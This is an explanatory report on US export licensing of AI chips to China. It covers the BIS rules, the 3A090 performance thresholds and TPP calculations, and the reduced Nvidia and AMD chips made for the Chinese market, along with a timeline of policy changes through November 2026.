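# US Export Licences for AI Chips Sold to China

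## How AI chips came to need a licence for China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for the sale of its most capable AI chips to China. The rule covers AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that companies use to build and run AI models, and mainly affects two American designers, Nvidia and AMD. At first the government refused almost every sale of top chips but allowed weaker versions. It later blocked the weaker versions too, then allowed them again. In January 2026 it opened a route for sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, but that route is now unused. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company no longer ships such chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds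 that Nvidia has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### What the chips do

A large AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Running the model means turning the user's text into numbers and multiplying them by the stored values, layer after layer. Training means finding those stored values. The computer guesses the next word in a passage, measures the error, adjusts the values slightly and repeats this across trillions of words. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a huge amount of it, and most of it can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred powerful cores, which suit long calculations in which each step depends on the last. An AI accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units side by side, with fast memory next to them to supply them with data.

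An H200 performs about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one chip would take more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2023. Ten thousand chips would take twelve days at full speed, but in practice they would need about a month, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

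Memory sets a separate minimum on the number of chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, and one H200 holds 141, so storing the model takes fifteen chips. A company with millions of users runs many copies at once. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, according to AsiaOne. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for one sizeable training cluster per company.

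### Who issues the licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS also writes the rules it applies, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its power to write them comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation act. ECRA lets the government keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments.

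Most goods leave the United States without a licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, its destination, its user and its purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns exporters in its licensing guidance that the user or purpose can trigger a requirement even where the destination alone does not. In October 2022, BIS added entries for accelerators to its control list and defined them by measured performance, so a chip that is fast enough needs a licence for China regardless of the buyer.

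ECRA also helps explain how the rules could change so often, because it exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect. The October 2022 rule's controls on chip-making equipment applied from the day of its release, and its controls on chips applied two weeks later. One company complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and others asked for longer notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a good reason to act quickly when a control is new, but less clearly a reason to do so for every later revision. The uncertainty hurts chipmakers, who commit to production many months before they know which rule will apply on the day of delivery.

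### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H200 in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. A law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, some goods from foreign factories count as "subject to the EAR" because American technology went into making them.

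Under the version for AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests, and a chip must meet both. One test concerns origin. The chip must be of a type on the control list, and it must either be the direct product of specified American software or technology or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant also counts if just one "major component" is such a product, meaning equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine built on American technology can therefore bring a factory's entire output of listed chips under the rule. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and production tools, so practically every leading accelerator meets this test, including those designed by non-American companies.

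The other test concerns destination. In 2022 a sale met it if the seller knew that the chip was going to China, or into equipment bound for China. BIS widened the test in 2023 to cover more countries, and Chinese companies' operations anywhere. The test has since become worldwide, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS kept it worldwide in November 2026. If the Taiwanese chip meets both tests, the rules treat it like an American one, and the seller must work out whether the transaction needs a licence.

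BIS applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputing centres. It explained that the rule had to cover foreign-made goods because many supercomputer parts use American technology but are not made in the United States, and more conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to those organisations' work (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

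### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) distinguish three kinds of movement. An export sends an item from the United States to another country, as when Nvidia ships servers from California to Shenzhen. A reexport sends an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Malaysia sells servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines the third kind as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, as when a Shenzhen company passes its servers to a laboratory in Beijing. All three can require a licence, so a chip may still need one after its original sale.

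The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the route for the H200 in January, eased the licensing policy only for exports from the United States. Reexports, which here include direct shipments from a foreign factory, stayed under the old, much harsher policy. An H200 from Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first to have any real chance of a licence for China.

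Much of the regulation depends on Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not on the list, so the rules name it separately each time. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on the location of a company's headquarters as well as its address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that firm operates. The requirement therefore covers sales to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

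### Two ways to read an application

When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies judge the application on its facts, with no default answer. BIS may still grant a licence under a presumption of denial or refuse one after case-by-case review.

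In October 2022 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced chips to China. It made an exception for chip-making items going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries, reviewing those applications case by case and considering the level of the technology, the customers and the applicant's compliance plans. The 2023 rule kept the presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and set a presumption of approval for most buyers in the other countries it newly covered.

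The licensing policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review, it forecast about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore deters some applications, so a count of refusals would understate its effect.

### The changes in order

- October 2022: BIS required a licence to send the most capable accelerators, and computers containing them, to China, under a presumption of denial.
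- October 2023: BIS redrew the performance limits, added more countries and extended the requirement to Chinese companies' operations abroad.
- April 2025: The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit under the limits, and so halted its sale to China.
- July 2025: The administration assured Nvidia that H20 sales could resume, a reversal that followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
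- December 2025: President Trump announced on 8 December that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as a legal analysis on JD Supra recounts.
- January 2026: BIS moved chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.
- Summer and autumn 2026: Licensed H200s reached Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.
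- November 2026: Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, and two days later a new BIS rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres anywhere.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

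Kress gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's import restrictions look like a better explanation than the new rule, although the halt and the rule came close together in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 itself, whereas the rule is mainly about computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as official US documents have done since an executive order of September 2026. An "SI semiconductor" in a recent rule is an AI chip.

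### What BIS said the controls were for

BIS said the 2022 rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. On human rights, it pointed to AI tools that monitor and track citizens.

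Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China's government works to remove the barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and commerce. BIS argued that this makes it harder to tell which items will end up in forbidden uses. BIS was writing about American help for Chinese chip factories, but the same reasoning applies to the chips. If a seller cannot tell a civilian buyer from a military one, a control on military buyers alone will not stop all sales to the military.

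The 2023 rule placed more emphasis on AI models. BIS wrote that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China sought such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also described its approach as "calibrated" and said that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. It cited ECRA, under which national security requires the United States to lead in science, technology and manufacturing.

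These aims can conflict. Refusing a sale denies China computing power, but it also denies the American company revenue, some of which it would spend on the next chip. BIS justified the January 2026 easing by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, so it could reverse its policy on the H200 by weighing the two aims differently, without retracting anything it had said in 2023.

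People also disagree about how broad the first aim is. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort, motivated by economic as well as military competition, to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. BIS's own wording is narrower, and the November 2026 rule fits the narrower reading in one respect: it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers and posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. That exemption would be hard to explain if the aim were to hold back China's technology industry in general, since recommender systems are central to the business of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

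## Working out whether a chip needs a licence

An exporter first finds the chip's place on BIS's Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI accelerators come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Entry 3A090 applies to graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable chips and custom designs, whatever the product is called. The exporter takes the manufacturer's published figures, does a short calculation and compares the result with the limits in the entry. It can ask BIS for a formal ruling on the classification, but usually does the work itself.

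### The 2022 test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's original test of October 2022, a chip came under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its connections to chips other than working memory also had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in both directions combined.

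Links matter because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange partial results. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip before the H100, scores 4,992 and has 600 GB/s links. BIS did not say that it based the limits on the A100, but they match that chip very closely.

A chip met the test only if it had both kinds of speed, so a designer could avoid the test by reducing just one. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China, kept the same AI computing speed but had its links cut to 400 GB/s. BIS wrote a year later that some chips not covered by the entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were.

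The 2022 wording also made the calculation ambiguous. BIS defined the bit length as the highest of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32-bit form, so on a literal reading the A100 would have scored 9,984. BIS's worked example pointed to using 16 bits, which gives 4,992. Companies complained that they could do the calculation in several ways, and BIS agreed that the notes needed rewriting.

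### The limits since 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links and introduced two defined measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The entry now has two main paragraphs:

- 3A090.a applies to a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its density. It also applies from a TPP of 1,600 if the density is 5.92 or more.
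- 3A090.b applies to a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, if its density is at least 1.6 but less than 5.92. It also applies from a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the entry with the same limits. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes made in November 2026 doesn't include any changes to these limits.

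A seller needs a licence to export a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China. For a data-centre chip in 3A090.b, the seller may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under BIS's 2023 rules, the seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object, and a seller who receives an objection cannot use the exception. The exception also excludes military users.

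### Calculating TPP

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A datasheet's figure in TOPS or teraflops normally includes that doubling, so the exporter multiplies the published figure by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

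Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Otherwise a designer could slow down only the 16-bit arithmetic and classify the chip by that format. Such a chip would still be very useful, because many companies run trained models at 8 bits or fewer.

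The exporter must also use the speed for dense matrices, meaning grids of numbers in which the chip processes every value. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros in grids where at least two of every four values are zero. The advertised speed counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the figure. Skipping zeros helps only with models that engineers have prepared to fit this pattern.

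The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip falls under 3A090.a whatever its density. Nvidia's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, about 989 trillion, and multiplying it by 16 gives 15,824. The dense 8-bit rate is twice as high and gives practically the same TPP. The 64-bit rate, 67 trillion, gives only 4,288, which does not count because it is lower. An exporter who used the sparse figure by mistake would get nearly 31,700, which would wrongly put the H200 above the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review.

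The exporter needs both measures to classify the H20. The chip's dense 16-bit rate is 148 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit in 3A090.b. That paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 meets the TPP condition but not the density one. Its die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits, measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The H20 is therefore outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

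### Why density counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. It excludes dies made with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding a cheap die of that kind to the package.

BIS added the performance density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, but a buyer could link all four to recover the original arithmetic capacity. Each chip would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would stay at 19.4, far above 5.92, and 3A090.a would still apply. The designer would have to divide the H100 into ten before each piece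 fell below the minimum TPP of 1,600. Ten small chips need more packaging, wiring and communication than one large one, so the workaround would still be possible but much more expensive.

Density also gives designers a reason to use more silicon than they need. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 stays outside the entry if its density is below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon. A single die cannot be that large, because the machines that print chip patterns expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, but a package can combine several dies to reach that area. AMD's MI300X and MI325X each contain roughly 2,400 square millimetres of countable silicon. A chip with that area could reach a TPP of about 3,800 before its density rose to 1.6.

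### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

A fast gaming card does much the same arithmetic as an AI accelerator. To avoid restricting more and more consumer products as they improve, BIS left out chips of any density that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A consumer chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card (about 5,285), falls under 3A090.a, but its seller can use the notification procedure.

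The phrase "designed or marketed" makes classification depend partly on what the seller intends and advertises. The entry could cover a chip sold in a server product but not the same chip sold in a gaming card. This spares ordinary consumers and shops much paperwork, but a buyer can still put gaming cards into a server. The 4,800 limit sets how powerful each card can be before BIS must be told of the sale.

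### Factories, servers and memory

A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know what a customer has designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires chip makers and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a until they have evidence to the contrary. An approved or authorised designer can supply that evidence in a datasheet. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packager can certify that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The simplest way to estimate the number is to multiply the die area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

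This transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP, but a factory can check it without relying on the customer. Morrison Foerster explains that in November 2026 BIS gave designers that are neither approved nor authorised fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

A restricted chip remains controlled when it is put into a server. Under the 2022 text, a computer fell under 4A090 if even one of its chips exceeded the 3A090.a limit. Some computers belong elsewhere on the list, for example because they encrypt data. BIS at first used a general phrase to include them, but companies objected that they could not apply it reliably. In 2023 BIS added a ".z" paragraph to nine other entries, so that a server that encrypts data and contains a restricted accelerator has a specific code, such as 5A002.z.

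Another paragraph, 3A090.c, controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package or stack. HBM already packaged with an accelerator does not need a separate classification, as long as the package's main function is processing.

### Eight chips compared

The table uses speeds and memory bandwidths from Nvidia's and AMD's specifications for the standard server versions, and the A100 figures are for the 80-gigabyte model. The densities of the MI325X and B200 are approximate because they depend on estimates of die area. The "January limits" are the Bureau of Industry and Security's ceilings for case-by-case review, which require a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

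| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a; within January limits |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a; within January limits |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a; within January limits |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside 3A090.a and .b; licence required since April 2025 |
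| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a; within January limits |
| AMD MI308 | No public figure | – | – | – | Licence required since April 2025 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,918 | about 9 | 6,000 | 3A090.a; within January limits |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 3A090.a; above both January limits |

A chip within the January limits still needs a licence, and its seller must meet other conditions before BIS will review the application case by case. One condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H800 may not meet this condition because it was made for China.

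The H20 and MI308 need licences because the government imposed requirements on them directly in April 2025, without changing the limits in 3A090. For Nvidia, it used an "is-informed" letter, which binds a named company without a published rule. An exporter that overlooks such a letter can therefore do the calculation correctly and still wrongly conclude that a chip needs no licence.

### What TPP leaves out

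A seller can calculate a chip's TPP in minutes, and an official can check it against a brochure. But TPP measures the most arithmetic the chip could do in theory, and real performance also depends on memory, connections and software.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model. The model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip must read all the model's stored values from memory each time. A model with 30 billion values at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much about 67 times a second, and the H100 about 56 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore produce text roughly a fifth faster than the H100, although its TPP is 15% of the H100's.

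The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the chip at once, because each value read from memory can serve all of them. At 16 bits, the model needs about one operation per user for each byte it reads. The H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck above about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users. At full load, the H100 could in theory produce about 16,500 words or word parts a second, and the H20 about 2,500. In practice, the chip must also keep each conversation in memory and reread it, so bandwidth matters more when conversations are long.

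TPP is a fair guide to how useful a chip is for training, because training involves a lot of arithmetic for each number read from memory. It can badly understate how useful a chip like the H20 is for running models, especially when users want quick answers or the model generates long outputs.

The other weakness of 3A090 is that it applies to chips one at a time. About 6.7 H20s have the same TPP as one H200, so a company would need about 67,000 H20s to match the total TPP of 10,000 H200s. Matching their actual performance would take more, because a larger cluster loses more time to communication, and the buyer would also pay for more power, buildings and networking. The density limit does not prevent this, because it is aimed at small, efficient chips, and the H20 is large with low arithmetic speed. BIS also removed the 2022 condition on links, so designers could keep them fast, and the H20's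 links run at 900 GB/s. BIS has since begun to count the combined TPP of multiple chips, but only for rented computing, where the November 2026 rule applies above a total of 12,000,000.

### The bandwidth limit of January 2026

The January 2026 rule partly addresses the memory problem. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s and a TPP below 21,000. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is a fast, stacked form of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts all traffic between the processor and its DRAM, whether the memory is inside or outside the package. An exporter may leave out memory reached over a link only if it counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, so moving memory to another board doesn't remove its bandwidth from the figures.

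BIS did not explain how it chose the two limits, but it named the H200 and MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X is only 82 points, or 0.4%, below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The tariff that collects the government's share of these sales also uses TPP and memory bandwidth, but with its own ranges.

None of the chips in the table fails on bandwidth alone, since the B200 exceeds both limits. The bandwidth condition matters more for future designs. If Nvidia cut the B200's TPP to 20,000 but kept its 8,000 GB/s memory, the chip would remain under a presumption of denial. Applicants must also report the speed of the chip's links, the capacity of the memory in its package and its peak power use, but the rule does not limit any of these.

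The bandwidth limit affects only how BIS reviews an application. It does not affect whether the seller needs a licence, because 3A090.a and 3A090.b still contain no memory test for accelerators. A new chip with a TPP below 1,600 and very fast memory would fall outside both paragraphs, even if it ran trained models very well. To stop its sale to a Chinese company with no military ties, BIS would have to change the entry or send the maker a letter, as it did with the H20.

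## Designing a weaker chip for the Chinese market

A company whose best chip needs a licence can apply for one, or it can make a slower version that needs none. Nvidia made slower versions in three rounds between 2022 and 2025, and AMD made at least one. The company can sell a chip below the limits to ordinary civilian buyers in China in any quantity. Such a chip is also fairly quick to produce, because the company can start from a chip it already makes and disable part of it. The main risk is that the US government changes the rules while the company holds stock that few customers outside China want.

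| Chip | Starting point | Main sacrifice | What it kept | What stopped free sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | A100 | Links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s | Arithmetic and memory | 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H800 | H100 | Links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s | AI arithmetic and memory | 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 | H100 | 85% of TPP | Fast links and memory | April 2025 letter |
| AMD MI308 | MI300 series | Not public | Not public | April 2025 licence requirement |
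| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | RTX Pro 6000 | No HBM | Newer Blackwell design | Beijing's opposition |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | B300 | One of two dies | HBM and fast links | No US approval |

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Nvidia avoided the October 2022 test by slowing the links between its chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the A800 and H800 as Nvidia's response to the controls on the A100 and H100.

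These links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, join the chips inside a server, usually eight. A separate network joins the servers, and Nvidia did not need to slow it. Suppose a training run on A100s spends 10% of its time waiting for NVLink. On A800s the waiting takes 50% longer, so the whole run takes 5% longer. Under the same assumption, a run on H800s takes 12.5% longer than on H100s, because Nvidia reduced the link speed by more.

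Engineers can recover some of that time by sending data while the chip is calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, by its own account, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. This left fewer units for the model's calculations but kept most of the chip busy.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that chips like the A800 were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted, and it removed the link condition. BIS said it had worked extensively on the new limits with its technical advisory committees, which include industry specialists. The limits took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year after Nvidia introduced the A800.

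Chinese companies can buy many chips in a year. The Congressional Research Service warns that controls can take so long to write that Chinese companies learn of them and build up stocks first. It adds that China's competition regulator set terms in 2020 that require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors. A weaker chip can therefore have a lasting effect even if BIS restricts it later.

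### Less arithmetic: the H20

Once link speed was no longer part of the test, Nvidia cut computing power instead. In November 2023 it announced the H20, along with two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores but the same 900 GB/s links. Its memory is faster and larger, at 96 gigabytes compared with the H100's 80.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the buyer does with the chip. A language model first reads the prompt, and because all the words are already available, the chip can process thousands of them together. It uses each value it fetches from memory for every word in the batch, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads. The model then generates the answer, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of this phase, at least when few people are using the chip.

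A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about two operations per parameter to read each token (word part) of a prompt. Reading a 10,000-token prompt therefore takes about 600 trillion operations, which at peak speed takes the H100 0.6 seconds and the H20 4.1. Generating a 1,000-token answer then takes about 18 seconds on the H100 and 15 on the H20, so the totals are nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.1 seconds. With a 1,000-token prompt, the H20 finishes first, in 15.4 seconds against the H100's 18.

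These figures are for a single user, and the H100 far outperforms the H20 when many people share a chip. But an operator can split the work, using chips with fast arithmetic to process prompts and H20s to generate answers.

Training is more like reading a prompt, except that calculating the adjustments to the model roughly triples the arithmetic. At full speed, 10,000 H20s would take 78 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 H200s would take 12. The gap is smaller for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model writes many trial answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Much of that work is generating the answers, which the H20 does well.

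Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance increased their H20 orders in early 2025 as interest in DeepSeek's cheap models grew. They describe the H20 as slower at training than Nvidia's chips for other markets but competitive with some of them at running models.

Much less is public about AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU* describes it, like the H20, as a chip designed to meet the US limits, but AMD has not published its speed. If the MI308 has as much advanced silicon as the MI300X, AMD could have given it a TPP about 60% higher than the H20's without making it subject to 3A090.

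### The April 2025 restrictions

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, which were the features Nvidia had kept. AMD (2025) disclosed on 15 April that the MI308 was subject to a new licence requirement and that the company expected to apply for licences.

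A Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department was acting on the president's directive to protect national and economic security, but the government told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a total capacity of at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, it would take about 4,500 of the chips to reach the 32-bit threshold. It would take about 100,000 to reach the 64-bit threshold, which matters more for simulating weapons. The main risk was therefore that H20s would be used to build a large AI cluster.

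The United States had restricted sales of chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, but that restriction applied only if the seller knew where the chips were going. Requiring a licence for every H20 sent to China removed the need to prove what the seller knew.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese companies were probably building such machines already. Nellis and Freifeld quote it as saying that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, "very likely in ..." of the supercomputer restriction. It said much the same of the machine on which DeepSeek trained V3. Whether DeepSeek's machine exceeded the limit depends on the numerical format used to measure its performance. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported add up to about 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit, but they would easily exceed it in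 TensorFloat-32, a faster and less precise Nvidia format.

### The reversal that summer

In July 2025 the administration told both companies that sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview cited by the Congressional Research Service that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" AI chip, and in August President Trump called the H20 obsolete. These public reasons had little to do with supercomputers. Others who favoured looser controls argued that sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers.

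Trade talks were under way at the time. In July BIS also dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. Some former US officials objected to using national security decisions to bargain for trade concessions or revenue. The H20's memory and links had not changed since April, so the reversal looks more like a change of priorities than a new assessment of the chip.

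The licence requirement for the H20 remained, but BIS began to grant licences under it. Fortune (2025) dates the first of these to July, but Nvidia says that the government granted its H20 licences in August and that it earned only about $60 million under them. Two obstacles were the US government's demand for 15% of the proceeds, which it had not written into any regulation, and pressure from Beijing on Chinese companies not to buy. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that the company had received some licences for its MI308 chip, according to TrendForce. AMD earned more than Nvidia did, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

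Little evidence shows how BIS treated applications for the H20 or MI308 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's accelerator sales slipped in the first quarter because it sold less to China, but that could equally reflect weak demand or licence refusals. BIS had also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, which caused delays, and Tom's Hardware lists the MI308 among the products that needed the agency's approval during that time. A House committee published licence records in November 2026, but they cover the H200 and MI325X, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report. They do not show how many H20 or MI308 applications succeeded.

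### After the H20: the RTX Pro 6000D and B30A

After the April letter, the H20's design no longer avoided the need for a licence. A new chip for China had to stay below the limits in 3A090 and have slower memory and links than the H20. Nvidia turned to its RTX Pro line, which uses the newer Blackwell design but has GDDR7, graphics memory that sits on the circuit board around the chip. GDDR7 is cheaper than HBM and much slower. The standard RTX Pro 6000 workstation card moves about 1,800 GB/s, so it could read the 60-gigabyte model in the example above 30 times a second, compared with 67 for the H20.

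The Chinese version, the RTX Pro 6000D, therefore lacked the feature that had made the H20 attractive. It met the American limits, but the Congressional Research Service, which also calls this chip the B40, reports that China's internet regulator effectively blacklisted it in September 2025.

The B30A was a much more ambitious proposal. Press reports in August 2025 described it as half of a B300, with one large die instead of two, and with HBM and fast links. It would have needed US approval. Trump said that month he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said he planned to sell China something better than the H20. But in November the White House reportedly told federal agencies it would not allow the B30A, and when Trump approved the H200 in December, he excluded Blackwell chips.

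Some members of Congress wanted to put that exclusion into law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that an earlier draft would have required the government to notify Congress of processor sales to adversaries if the processor was at least as capable as the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to escape US controls.

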